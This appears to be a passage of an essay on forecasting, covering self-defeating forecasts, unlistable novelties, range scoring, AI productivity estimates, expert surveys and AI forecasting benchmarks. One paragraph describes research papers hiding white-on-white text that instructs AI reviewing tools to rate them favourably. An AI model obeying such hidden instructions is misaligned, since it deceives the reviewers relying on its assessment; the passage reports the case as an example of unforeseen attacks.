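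One study lets us partly separate the effects of the Ebola response from errors in the model. The original model had projected 23,000 cases in Liberia for 31 October, but the country reported 6,525. Washington and Meltzer (2015), in *Effectiveness of Ebola Treatment Units and Community Care Centers*, used the same model to estimate that isolating patients and burying the dead safely had prevented 9,097 cases since 23 September. That leaves a gap of more than 7,000 cases. Measures and changes in behaviour before 23 September could account for some of them, and faults in the model for others. Washington and Meltzer also chose the shares of patients in isolation to make the model match the reported cases, so the match doesn't test the model independently.

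Sierra Leone provides clearer evidence of a faulty projection. It also received help, yet it had more cases than the model projected it would have without help. If the help prevented any cases, the projection was too low by even more than the table suggests.

Other modellers made similar mistakes. Chretien, Riley and George (2015), in *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic*, found that 18 of 22 forecasts that assumed no further response were too high. The error grew by 29% with each extra week forecast ahead, and was 90% lower in models that included some slowing of growth. King, Domenech de Cellès and colleagues (2015), in *Avoidable errors in the modelling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens*, showed that common ways of fitting such models can lead to large errors and far too much confidence. King told Infection Control Today that the predictions had failed "not only because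 of the successful intervention".

### Telling an averted outcome from a wrong forecast

When a predicted disaster doesn't happen, people can disagree about whether the warning prevented it or it was never coming. The Ebola case suggests how to test both explanations. The dates are the easiest evidence to check, since a warning can't have caused a change that began before anyone saw the warning. The forecast's accuracy before people had time to react also helps a little. CDC's model was within 9% two weeks ahead, which shows that it had captured the recent trend but is almost no evidence about the following four months.

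A better test is to rerun the original model, changing only the inputs that represent the measures people took. Those inputs should come from records, not from values chosen to make the model fit. If the model then reproduces the outcome, the claim that people averted something worse becomes much more credible. Comparing places that took the same measures at different times also helps, because if the measures caused the decline, it should start later in places that took them later.

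These tests are especially necessary when the forecaster hopes to be wrong. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of a doctor who predicts an illness in order to prevent it. Accuracy is the wrong goal for such a forecast, but a forecaster who wants action also has a reason to exaggerate, and she can later describe any miss as a success. The Economist's *Predictions with a purpose* suggested that some Ebola forecasts were meant to keep the disease in the headlines. World Health Organization officials warned of up to 10,000 new cases a week within two months, even though the outbreak had begun to level off at about 1,000 a week. A forecaster can guard against this suspicion by stating in advance which measures would reduce the predicted harm, and by how much.

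### Checks before publishing a forecast

The first step is to find out who will read the forecast and whether they can affect the outcome. A forecast in a specialist journal may reach nobody who hires or trains workers, while the same forecast in a central bank's report reaches people who set interest rates. It is harder to estimate how strongly readers will react. One way is to show the forecast to a random half of a group of employers and compare how many people each half hires over the following months. This measures how individual employers react to the forecast, but not how they react to one another.

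A forecast can change the outcome only if people react before the date it covers. A forecast of next month's employment leaves almost no time to act, but one for 2030 leaves time for new laws and for students to finish a different degree.

If the likely reaction is large, a conditional forecast is often better than a single figure. CDC's figure of 550,000 was conditional, but its condition was almost certain not to be met. Peter Piot, who co-discovered the Ebola virus, objected in the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's *Expert reaction to Centers for Disease Control (CDC) estimate* (2014) that nobody should assume that all efforts would have no effect. A useful set of conditional forecasts includes at least one condition that could plausibly be met. A forecaster who mainly wants to test her method can also leave a sealed forecast with a third party until the date has passed, which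 prevents anyone from reacting to it but also means it can't warn anyone.

In May 2025, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told the news site Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years. Employers, students and legislators all read such warnings, and their reactions have opposing effects. An employer who expects AI to do the work can stop hiring juniors within weeks, which helps make the warning come true. Students who choose other fields would leave fewer graduates competing for the remaining jobs, but most of that effect would take years to reach the labour market. Legislators could subsidise junior posts, but that would also take time. If readers believe the warning, its self-fulfilling effects may therefore come first. Nobody has measured how strong any of these reactions are, so a fall in junior hiring would not by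 itself show that Amodei was right about the technology.

Kulveit and colleagues' warning about gradual disempowerment is meant partly for governments, which could act on it strongly but slowly. But without an agreed measure of human influence, nobody will be able to tell whether the warning helped prevent disempowerment or was mistaken. Forecasts of specific indicators, with and without a specific policy, would make it possible to tell.

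The Federal Reserve and Congress are the readers with the most power to change the employment ratio in December 2030. They could respond to a credible forecast of a large fall by cutting interest rates or spending more, so such a forecast should state which policies it assumes and give a second range that assumes a strong response. A forecast close to today's ratio gives them little reason to act, so publishing it should hardly affect the outcome.

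## Checking whether the possible outcomes can be listed

To assign probabilities, a forecaster lists the possible outcomes and divides 100% among them. Any outcome she leaves out gets no probability, however good her data are. The list is easy to make for next month's unemployment rate, since the rate must be a percentage. Listing what people will use AI for in 2030 is much harder, because some uses probably haven't occurred to anyone yet. The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman argues that evolution and technology keep producing possibilities that nobody could have listed beforehand. Where he is right, a forecaster has to ask a different question or reserve some probability for outcomes she can't name.

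### The adjacent possible

Kauffman's "adjacent possible" is the set of things one step away from what exists now. People or organisms reach them by changing or combining existing things, and each new thing brings others within reach. *Dynamics on expanding spaces* (2017) explains that the idea covers molecules, genomes, words and machines. *The dynamics of correlated novelties* (Tria, Loreto and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of sharing video online, which was not yet possible when internet connections carried 14.4 kilobits per second.

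Possibilities can keep expanding and still be easy to list. *The use of knowledge in open-ended systems* (2024) defines a set of possibilities as open-ended if something new becomes possible at the next step. Chess meets this definition because each move opens up new positions, yet a computer can list every position that is one move away. Kauffman makes the stronger claim that many new possibilities are unprestatable, meaning that nobody can list them in advance or, therefore, give them probabilities.

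Kauffman's best-known example is the screwdriver. It can turn a screw, open a tin of paint, wedge a door or, tied to a stick, spear a fish. These uses have no natural order, so we can't work through them as we could chess moves, and we would never know that we had reached the last one. In *Beyond Reductionism Twice* (2013), Kauffman makes the same point about engine blocks. As he tells the story, early tractor builders had an engine so heavy that it broke every frame they mounted it on, until one of them noticed that the engine block was rigid enough to be the frame.

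### An argument that no law covers new functions

Longo, Montévil and Kauffman (2012), in *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere*, turned this idea into an argument about biology. In outline, it runs:

1. To predict a system from laws, as physicists do, a scientist must first state its phase space, the set of quantities that describe it and the values they can take.
2. In evolution, the relevant quantities include the functions of an organism's parts, such as hearing, and new functions keep appearing.
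3. The possible uses of a part are indefinite in number and have no order, so no procedure can list them. Nobody can therefore state the future phase space, or write equations for how life will move through it.
4. Nobody can list the future niches either, and a scientist would need those to solve the equations.
5. Therefore no law entails the evolution of living things.

Longo and colleagues' main example is the swim bladder. Water got into the lungs of some fish, leaving a sac that held both water and air. The sac could then evolve into a bladder with a new function, keeping the fish from sinking or rising. The bladder also created a place where a worm or bacterium might evolve to live, although natural selection had not favoured the bladder for that reason. Longo and colleagues say that the bladder "enables" the worm but does not cause it.

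Being unsure how many things a system will contain is a much smaller problem than not knowing what kinds are possible. Physicists can model a system in which the number of particles varies, because they know what kinds of particle can appear and how likely each number is. There was no comparable list of possible organs before swim bladders evolved.

The argument depends mostly on its third premise. Longo and colleagues support it by asking whether anyone could name all the human traits that might take on a new function in the next three million years. They write that everybody says no, because nobody could list all the environments in which humans might live, or know when the list was complete. This is convincing about people, but it doesn't prove that no procedure could produce a list. A procedure that listed every possible English sentence would include every use that a sentence can describe.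 The list would not help a forecaster, who couldn't tell which sentences described real uses or how likely each use was. The premise therefore holds for practical forecasting, though it is doubtful as a mathematical claim.

The conclusion also doesn't rule out every prediction. Longo and colleagues themselves mention that octopuses and vertebrates independently evolved strikingly similar eyes. Some solutions seem to recur often enough for a biologist to expect them without a law that entails them.

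### Popper on future knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper's argument against predicting history doesn't depend on anyone's list of possibilities. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he reasoned that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that no scientific method can predict how knowledge will grow, because anyone who knew today what scientists will discover tomorrow would already have made the discovery. He concluded that nobody can predict the future course of history.

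That point applies only to the content of a discovery. Mathematicians can predict that someone will find a prime number larger than the largest known today without knowing which one. Similarly, a forecaster can extrapolate the cost of a known technology without knowing which inventions will continue the trend. Popper accepted predictions that certain developments will follow under certain conditions. He argued against theories of history as a whole, such as Marxism, though an article in Mises Wire mentions the possible defence that Marx described tendencies which were not inevitable.

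Popper's argument means that nobody can fully describe the method that will replace today's AI methods, or the ways it will fail. Forecasters can still estimate the chance that some new method will replace today's by 2030.

### From organisms to economies

In *Economics for a creative world*, Koppl, Kauffman and colleagues (2015) extended the biological argument to economies. They argue that an economy's phase space is not stable either, so no law entails how the economy will develop, and that the variety of things people trade keeps growing. One of Kauffman's examples is a man in Japan whose apartment was too small for his books. When the iPad came out, he scanned the books to read on it, then started a business scanning books for other people. A list of Japanese industries made a few years earlier is very unlikely to have included this business.

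Pelikan (2015), in a comment also titled *Economics for a creative world*, agreed with part of this and criticised other parts. He favoured "stochastic causality", in which causes determine the odds of an outcome rather than the outcome itself. Koppl and colleagues answered that this does not get rid of unprestatable change. They are right, because we can't assign odds to outcomes without first listing them. In *Creative evolution in economics*, Devereaux, Koppl and Kauffman (2024) have since worked on an approach to economic theory that allows for "unlistability".

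But the analogy with evolution is imperfect because people look ahead, whereas mutations follow no plan. An entrepreneur usually has to describe her product to investors before she can sell it, so a forecaster who talks to investors may hear of a new use months or years before it spreads.

The argument also matters less for totals, such as the number of people employed. People who work in businesses nobody has thought of yet will still count as employed, and the total can't fall below zero or exceed the population. A forecaster can therefore put a range on how many people will have jobs, even if Koppl and colleagues are right that no law determines which businesses will exist.

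### Counting novelties without naming them

Researchers can also model how often new things appear without saying what they will be. Tria and colleagues do this with an urn of coloured balls. They draw a ball at random and return it with ρ more balls of the same colour, which makes that colour more likely to be drawn again. If the colour has never come up before, they also add ν + 1 balls, each in a colour new to the urn. The colours in the urn that they have not yet drawn represent the adjacent possible.

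After many draws, the urn holds about ν undrawn balls for every colour seen so far, and about ρ balls in total for every draw. If D is the number of different colours seen in N draws, then

chance that the next colour is new ≈ (ν/ρ) × (D/N)

Tria and colleagues show that D therefore grows in proportion to N^(ν/ρ) as long as ν is smaller than ρ. With ν = 1 and ρ = 2, the exponent is one half. After 10,000 draws, about 100 colours have appeared, and the next ball has a 0.5% chance of being a new colour. Reaching 200 colours takes 40,000 draws in total. In an older urn model by Fred Hoppe, new colours appear but do not bring others with them, and their number grows only with the logarithm of N.

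Tria and colleagues compared the power law with records of what people wrote, listened to, edited and tagged online. The last column follows from the exponents.

| Data | What counts as new | Exponent | Increase in novelties when the data grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 4,600 English e-books | a word's first appearance | 0.45 | 2.8 times |
| Last.fm, a music site | first play of an artist | 0.56 | 3.6 times |
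| Last.fm | first play of a song | 0.68 | 4.8 times |
| Wikipedia | a contributor's first edit of a page | 0.77 | 5.9 times |
| del.icio.us, a bookmarking site | first use of a tag | 0.78 | 6.0 times |

Each exponent was fitted to the data, and the urn can produce any exponent between 0 and 1, so the match supports the form of the law but not any particular exponent. The match also doesn't show that the possibilities were expanding, because every common word in the e-books was already in a dictionary. *Zipf's, Heaps' and Taylor's laws are determined by the expansion into the adjacent possible* (2018) addresses this objection with an urn that contains all its colours from the start. New colours eventually run out in that urn, so the power law breaks down. However, a very long fixed list can also produce a power law if a few items are common and most are rare, as is true of words.

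Timing is better evidence that one novelty leads to another. In all the data sets, related items came in bunches, such as several songs by an artist the listener had just discovered. Shuffling the records greatly reduced this bunching. Tria and colleagues admit that they could observe only what people did, not everything that had become possible.

The number of novelties can follow a regular curve even when nobody can name the next one. A forecaster can extend that curve to estimate how many novelties will appear, as long as its exponent stays the same.

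### Predicting which things will combine

Some of the content is predictable too, at least when new things combine old ones. *Predicting the Future of AI with AI* (Krenn, Buffoni and colleagues, 2022) built a network of about 64,000 concepts from 143,000 papers on AI, linking two concepts if a title or abstract mentioned both. It then tested ten methods for predicting which unlinked pairs would be linked up to five years later. *Anticipating Innovation Using Large Language Models* (Fenoaltea, Santoro and colleagues, 2026) did something similar with the codes patent offices use to classify technologies. It found that the wording of patents in two separate fields tends to become more alike years before a patent combines the fields.

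Both groups report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen pair that did combine ranks higher than a randomly chosen pair that did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. Krenn and colleagues' best methods reached 0.93, and more than 0.995 for pairs that later appeared together in at least three papers. Fenoaltea and colleagues reached about 0.94.

These high scores don't mean the forecasters could list the next inventions. Fenoaltea and colleagues counted a pair as a real combination only if it appeared much more often than chance would explain, and set the cut-off so that 0.005% of the candidates qualified. Among a million candidate pairs, that is 50. With an AUC of 0.94, the average real combination still ranks below 6% of the other pairs, or about 60,000. A research funder could still use such a ranking to decide where to look.

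The most important combinations may be the hardest to predict. In *Science and Technology Advance through Surprise*, Shi and Evans (2019) could distinguish the next year's combinations from random ones with an AUC of 0.95 to 0.98 in biomedicine, physics and patents, though random combinations are easy to reject because most make no sense. But the biomedical papers with the highest surprise scores under their model, for both their topics and the journals they drew on, were about five times as likely as a random paper to be among the most cited 10% of their year.

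All these studies also begin with a list. A patent code must exist before anyone can predict what it will combine with. Krenn and colleagues took their concepts from papers published up to 2020, so a test that starts from the 2016 network can include terms that a forecaster in 2016 would not have had, because nobody had used them yet.

In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026), Li, Tang and colleagues gave language models the recent papers on a machine learning topic and asked for five ideas that researchers would pursue in the following months, without providing a list of possible answers. With one way of summarising the papers, at least one of the five ideas matched a later paper in 76% of cases for GPT-4.1 and 95% for the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. The Qwen2.5 models' ideas were also broader, which makes a match more likely but less informative. Li and colleagues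 could not determine how much of the difference this explained, or rule out that the models had seen some of the later papers in training. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) reports that leading models forecast scientific progress poorly even though they get nearly perfect scores on some tests of existing knowledge.

Forecasts of AI's misuse show the same trade-off between breadth and usefulness. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) described many ways criminals and governments might use the technology, including impersonating people with synthetic speech. A year later, fraudsters imitated a chief executive's voice, apparently with AI, and persuaded the head of a British energy firm to transfer €220,000.

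Brundage and colleagues expected new attacks on the weaknesses of AI systems, but they did not foresee that people would hide instructions in ordinary documents for AI models to obey. In 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found 17 research papers with hidden text, some of it white on a white background, telling AI tools to review them favourably. This trick works only if models follow instructions in the documents they read and reviewers leave their reading to models, and neither was common in 2018. Someone relying on the report's broad category would have been right to expect attacks, but would not have known to check documents for hidden text.

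### Keeping a place for "something else"

A forecaster can include such a category explicitly by adding "something else" to her list and giving it a probability. If she has a record of past cases, she can use the urn formula to estimate that probability. As an invented example, suppose an agency has collected 2,000 reports of harm from AI and sorted them into 50 kinds, and the number of kinds has been growing as the square root of the number of reports. The chance that the next report will be of a new kind is then ½ × 50/2,000, or about 1.3%. Over the next 1,000 reports, the agency should expect about 11 new kinds, since 50 × √(3,000/2,000) is about 61. It could set aside staff to handle them without knowing what they will be. *Twitter as an innovation process with damping effect* gives a fuller version of the formula, which also accounts for how many colours the urn held at the start.

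The result depends on how finely the agency sorts its reports, because narrower categories make more reports count as new. It also holds only if new kinds keep appearing in the same way, which may not happen after a major change in the technology. It indicates how often something new will happen, but not how bad it will be.

Without a record, people tend to give the category of unlisted outcomes too little probability. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start and asked how often each would be the cause. Some saw a version with several major causes missing. They should have added the share for those causes to "all other problems", but even experienced mechanics raised that category only about half as much as they should have. A forecaster who has just finished a long list of AI's effects is likely to make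 the same mistake.

The method fails more seriously when nobody can say what "something else" would look like. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) combines several views of what consciousness requires into an estimate of whether AI systems have it. The paper considers adding an unknown theory to cover views nobody has thought of, but objects that it is unclear what probability the theory should get or what it would predict about a given system. If the theory predicts nothing, evidence cannot change the probability the forecaster first gave it.

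Defining the category by its effects avoids part of this problem. *A Bayesian Model of Credence in Low Energy Supersymmetry* (2024) estimates how confident physicists should be in supersymmetry, a proposed theory of elementary particles. For each finding that supersymmetry or a rival theory could explain, the model includes the hypothesis that some other theory explains it. Nobody has to describe the other theory, but it must explain the finding, so evidence can change its probability.

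The same approach works for harms. Suppose a bank puts the yearly chance of a day-long payment failure at 4%, counting only the causes on its list. If past failures suggest that one in five had an unlisted cause, the total should be 5%. *A Bayesian Variant of Shafer's Commonalities For Modelling Unforeseen Events* (2013) describes this as inflating the probability of an event to cover unforeseen events with similar consequences. A stress test goes further and starts from the failure, whatever its cause. The paper also points out that someone who worries about unforeseen events can rationally refuse to bet either for or against an outcome, because something she hasn't thought of might make either bet turn out badly. Her refusal doesn't mean her probabilities are inconsistent.

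### Signs of an open list

The first thing to check is the wording of the question. The possible outcomes can be listed if the question is about an amount within fixed limits, but usually not if it is about which products, jobs or crimes will appear. General-purpose tools make a complete list less likely, because their users can find new uses without asking the maker. Old lists are also good evidence. If a list from 2016 lacked many of the uses of AI that matter today, a list made today will probably have similar gaps in 2036.

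An analyst can also ask two teams to list possible effects independently, then use the overlap to estimate how many there are in total. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population in the same way, by marking and releasing the animals they catch and counting how many turn up in a second catch. If each team lists 20 effects and four appear on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 20/4, or 100, of which the teams have found 36. The true total is probably higher, because experts tend to think of the same things. The estimate also covers only what people can think of today, so a large overlap does not prove that the list is complete.

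Forecasters can sometimes turn an open question into a closed one. Nobody can list all the ways people might lose influence over their institutions, but a forecaster can estimate the chance that a court will still be able to overturn a government decision made by an AI system, without listing every way the court could lose that power.

The possible values of the US employment ratio for December 2030 are known, because it has to lie between 0% and 100% whatever jobs exist by then. A forecaster can't list in advance the new occupations AI will create, but can instead estimate the share of workers whose occupation has no entry in the government's 2018 classification, based on how quickly new occupations appeared in the past.

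## Stating AI's effects as probabilities and ranges

Nobody can score a claim such as "AI will hollow out office work" until its author restates it as a probability or a range. To do that, she has to say what she expects and how sure she is.

### Turning a claim into a question with an answer

*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) defines a forecasting question by the date someone asks it, the date it resolves, and the outcome. People also need to agree beforehand on a resolution rule for determining the outcome. For office work, the question could be what share of the US labour force will hold white-collar jobs in January 2030, using the government's first published figure and a list of white-collar occupations fixed in advance. The rule needs to specify the first figure because statisticians later revise their estimates,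 and a fixed list keeps new job titles from changing the result.

This share changes slowly, so its last known value is a fair baseline. It was 20.4% at the start of 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey. Someone who expects offices to empty might give an 80% range of 16% to 19%. If she expects this only with very fast AI progress, she should add that condition, say who will judge whether it was met, and withdraw the forecast if it wasn't.

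The Brier score is for yes-or-no events, so to use it here she would have to split the question into several, such as whether the share will be below 19%. Statisticians also have a score for ranges, the interval score. For an 80% range it is

score = width of the range + 10 × distance by which the outcome misses the range

and lower is better. Suppose one forecaster gives 20% to 22% and another gives 18% to 24%. If the share turns out to be 21%, they score 2 and 6. If it is 19.5%, the first scores 2 + 10 × 0.5 = 7, while the second still scores 6.

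The factor of 10 rewards forecasters for giving honest ranges. Lowering the bottom of a range by one point always adds 1 to the score, but removes 10 if the outcome is lower still. Lowering it therefore improves the expected score as long as the chance of such a low outcome is more than one in ten, which is the chance that an 80% range should leave on each side.

### One formula with two sets of inputs

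Many published figures for AI's effects come from formulas, and the best way to judge them is to look at the inputs. In 2024 Daron Acemoglu, in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, and Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, in *AI and Growth*, estimated how much AI would raise total factor productivity, the amount an economy produces from given labour and capital. They used the same formula:

productivity gain = share of GDP from exposed tasks × share of those tasks that are profitable to automate × average cost savings × labour share

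Exposed tasks are those that AI could do or help with. The labour share converts savings on labour into savings on total costs. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares the inputs:

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP from exposed tasks | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of those profitable to automate | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
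| Average cost savings | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour share, adjusted for exposure | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| Gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | about 10 |

No input differs by more than a factor of three, but Aghion and Bunel's are all higher, and the inputs are multiplied together. The share of tasks exposed to AI matters most. Replacing only that share in Acemoglu's calculation with Aghion and Bunel's figure would raise his result from 0.66% to 2.0%. Replacing only the share of exposed tasks that are profitable to automate would give 1.4%, and replacing only the cost savings would give 1.0%. Better evidence on which tasks AI can do would therefore do more to settle this dispute than better evidence on how much it saves.

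A reader who can't choose between the papers could let each input take either paper's value, which gives 16 combinations. Half of the results lie between 1.4% and 3.1%, with a median of 2.1%, so both published figures are at the extremes. But this method treats the inputs as unrelated. If AI handles more tasks than Acemoglu assumes, it will probably also save more on each, which makes results near the extremes more likely.

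The range also covers only the values in these two papers. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) used a similar formula and got about 20% over ten years. Its exposed share was 19.9%, close to Acemoglu's, but it assumed that automating these tasks would always be profitable and projected an average productivity gain of 175% on them. That projection extends an experiment in which each year of progress in AI models cut the time people needed for a task by 8%. The formula also assumes that the economy's mix of tasks stays the same. It doesn't account for faster research, so even this estimate could be too low.

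Economists can measure total productivity growth, but they can't directly observe AI's share of it. Aghion and Bunel's estimate of that share is 0.68 percentage points a year, about as much as the information technology boom added in the late 1990s. An effect that large should be easy to see in total growth, but Acemoglu's estimate of 0.07 points a year would be too small to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations.

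### Putting a range on a technology trend

Inputs such as cost savings depend on how fast the technology improves, and forecasters often estimate that rate by extrapolating a past trend. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond (2016), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how wide the range around such a trend should be. They modelled the logarithm of cost for 53 technologies as a random walk with drift, meaning that it changes each year by a constant amount plus a random shock.

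In the simplest version, a forecaster has m past yearly changes. She extends their average τ years into the future. If K is the standard deviation of the yearly changes, then

variance of the forecast error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from τ years of new shocks. The second arises because she estimated the trend from only m changes, and the error in that estimate adds up each year. This term grows with the square of the lead time, so with a short record it soon exceeds the first.

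Suppose the cost of running an AI model of a given ability has halved every year for six years, and K is 0.3 in natural logarithms. The central forecast for four years ahead is 1/16 of today's cost, or about 6%. The variance is 0.09 × (4 + 16/6) = 0.6, which gives an 80% range of about 2% to 17% of today's cost. The range should be a little wider, because K is also an estimate.

Farmer and Lafond tested their method by making forecasts from many past dates, using only the data available at each one. After rescaling, the forecast errors followed roughly the same distribution across very different technologies. They also found that a shock in one year tends to carry over into the next, which widens the forecast range further.

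The method assumes that the underlying rate of improvement stays constant, and for AI it may not. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a system's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the system completes in 50% of attempts. The time horizon has doubled about every seven months since 2019, but about every four months in more recent data. Over four years, the slower rate multiplies it by about 116 and the faster one by 4,096. The choice of which period to extrapolate from can therefore affect a forecast more than any formula for the errors around the trend.

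Even a perfect forecast of the time horizon would not be enough to predict AI's social effects. METR's tasks are mostly in software and have clear criteria for success, and a system that fails half the time needs someone to check its work. In the productivity formula, a longer time horizon would raise the share of exposed tasks, but whether automating them is profitable also depends on wages, regulation and the cost of reorganising a firm.

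### What economists and AI specialists expect

The 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute and its co-authors collected separate forecasts of AI's capabilities and its economic effects. From October 2025 to February 2026, economists, AI specialists, superforecasters and 401 members of the public gave probabilities for three levels of AI progress by 2030. They then forecast the US economy, both overall and assuming each level of progress.

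In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses all freelance programmers, paralegals and customer-service agents, and robots can help in any home or factory. The scenarios describe what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as people, not how widely it is used.

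Economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. Superforecasters were slightly more sceptical, giving slow progress 45% and rapid progress 13%. The table shows each group's median forecasts, first overall and then under the rapid scenario. Growth is the yearly average over the five years before the date.

| Group | GDP growth, 2030 | GDP growth, 2050 | Labour force participation, 2030 | Labour force participation, 2050 |
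|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% / 3.3% | 2.5% / 3.5% | 61.0% / 59.1% | 58.3% / 55.0% |
| AI specialists | 2.5% / 3.7% | 3.0% / 5.3% | 61.1% / 60.0% | 60.0% / 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% / 3.7% | 2.5% / 4.0% | 62.0% / 59.0% | 58.2% / 54.6% |
| Public | 2.4% / 3.5% | 2.8% / 4.5% | 62.0% / 60.6% | 60.0% / 57.7% |

It may seem odd that economists expect major advances in AI but nearly ordinary growth. A simple check shows that these views are consistent. An overall forecast should roughly equal the forecasts for the separate scenarios, weighted by their probabilities. Economists' medians for growth to 2030 were 2.0%, 2.6% and 3.3%, so

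0.39 × 2.0 + 0.47 × 2.6 + 0.14 × 3.3 ≈ 2.5

Economists gave rapid AI progress a low probability, and even if it happened, they expected it to add less than one percentage point to growth. Their most common explanation was that electricity and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. Under rapid progress, they expected AI to assist with only 24% of working hours in 2030, up from an estimated 3% in 2024.

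The groups differed less from one another than members of the same group did. In the survey, about 84% of the variance in economists' forecasts of growth to 2030 came from individual economists' own uncertainty, since each gave a wide range. Another 16% came from disagreement about the effects of a given AI progress scenario, and only 0.3% from disagreement about which scenario was likely. For forecasts of participation in 2050, those last two shares were 40% and 0.2%.

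If this is right, knowing how capable AI will be in 2030 would settle little of the economists' dispute. But the scenarios are broad, and two economists considering rapid progress may have imagined different AI systems. Some of their apparent disagreement about economics may therefore be about AI. According to the survey paper, this effect is small, because respondents interpreted the scenarios in similar ways in their written explanations.

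The survey also produced an estimate that rapid AI progress would eliminate about 10 million jobs by 2050. Economists expected labor force participation to fall from 62% to 55.0% with rapid progress and to 59.2% with slow progress. The 4.2-point gap, applied to 270 million people aged 16 and over, is about 11 million, which the authors rounded down. They warn that the rapid and slow scenarios may also differ in other ways, so the gap doesn't isolate AI's effect.

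A conditional forecast doesn't isolate the condition's effect on the outcome whenever the two share a cause. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* gives the example of asking whether the economy will be bad if the Democrats win an election. The answer may be yes only because a bad economy helps them win.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the survey's medians. Only about 3% of the experts invited completed it, and the economists among them were younger and more often European than those invited, though their answers were reweighted to correct for this. The prizes also went to the best explanations rather than the most accurate forecasts, so nobody stood to earn money by being right. The overall medians for participation in 2050 are also unusual. The Congressional Budget Office, which advises Congress, projects about 62%, almost four points above the economists' median.

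### How earlier forecasts have turned out

Some forecasts of AI capabilities can now be checked, and good forecasters have often been too cautious. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and AI experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so in July 2025. Astral Codex Ten gives a more recent example from the summer of 2026, when top forecasters saw only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem (one of a set of famous problems in mathematics) that year.

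These misses don't necessarily show that the forecasters' method is wrong. Progress on one capability tends to come with progress on others, so a long list of misses may reflect one large mistake about the years 2022 to 2026. But superforecasters usually start from how often something happened in the past and adjust a little, which works badly when the rate is rising. Astral Codex Ten suggests that reasoning from one big idea, such as the steady returns to larger models, may work better in AI than it usually does.

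Other forecasts have predicted faster progress than occurred. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a research group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research by 2027. In early 2026 the group graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. It estimated that progress on the quantitative predictions had run at roughly two thirds of the predicted pace, and that most of the qualitative ones were about on schedule. The group was grading its own work, and the scenario's most dramatic predictions were for later years.

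One forecast that gave a range has been reasonably accurate. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by the Forecasting Research Institute, extrapolated the accuracy of language models to forecast that they would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% range from January 2026 to November 2027. The institute later reported that they had probably done so in July 2026, earlier than the central estimate but well within the range.

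All of these forecasts concern what AI can do. Hardly any precise forecasts of its effects on society can be checked yet. In May 2025, Dario Amodei suggested that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years, a period that ends in 2030. Economists in the survey expected 5%, or 6% with rapid progress. Because "could" doesn't state a probability, we won't be able to tell how accurate Amodei was even once we know the outcome. Someone who correctly predicted the mathematics medals has shown that she understands AI progress, but she may not know how employers will respond to it.

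### Whether AI forecasters move the limits

AI systems now make forecasts themselves, and their results have improved quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* explains that the benchmark scores them on questions drawn from data series, such as economic statistics, and from prediction markets, where people bet on events. By July 2026, the accuracy of the best systems was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters, and one system ranked above them on market questions for the first time.

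The human scores come from 2024, however, and the institute has to adjust statistically because people and machines answered different questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the machines keep improving while the human scores they are compared with stay fixed. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' forecasts, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness. Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous forum analyst, points out that forecasters on market questions saw the market price. None of the 527 forecasters tested by August 2026 had clearly beaten that price, so a good score on these questions may depend heavily on the judgment of the people who set the price.

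Tournaments where people and machines answer the same questions avoid the frozen baseline. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a team of ten professional forecasters has repeatedly faced a team of the ten best AI systems. The AI team trailed by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025. By summer 2026 the gap was 0.26 points, far too small to distinguish from luck, according to Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026). Four of the professionals still beat every individual AI system. In September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, which is open to anyone, although Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* notes that its human entrants are not necessarily the world's best.

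The lead times are short. The cup covers four months, and the 297 questions in Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament opened from January and were all settled by May. These results show that AI can match people at lead times where people already had skill, but they don't test whether AI has extended the forecast horizon.

The little evidence on longer-range forecasts is less favorable to AI. *Prompting for Policy* (2025) compared AI forecasts of the euro-area economy with those of human experts. The AI forecasts of long-term inflation were almost never more accurate than the experts'. The study left out ties, so its win rates may rest on few cases, and it used older models. Testing AI on long-range questions from the past is difficult, because a model trained on later data may reproduce the answer from that data instead of forecasting it. Lee and colleagues describe how such leaks inflated early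 claims about AI forecasting.

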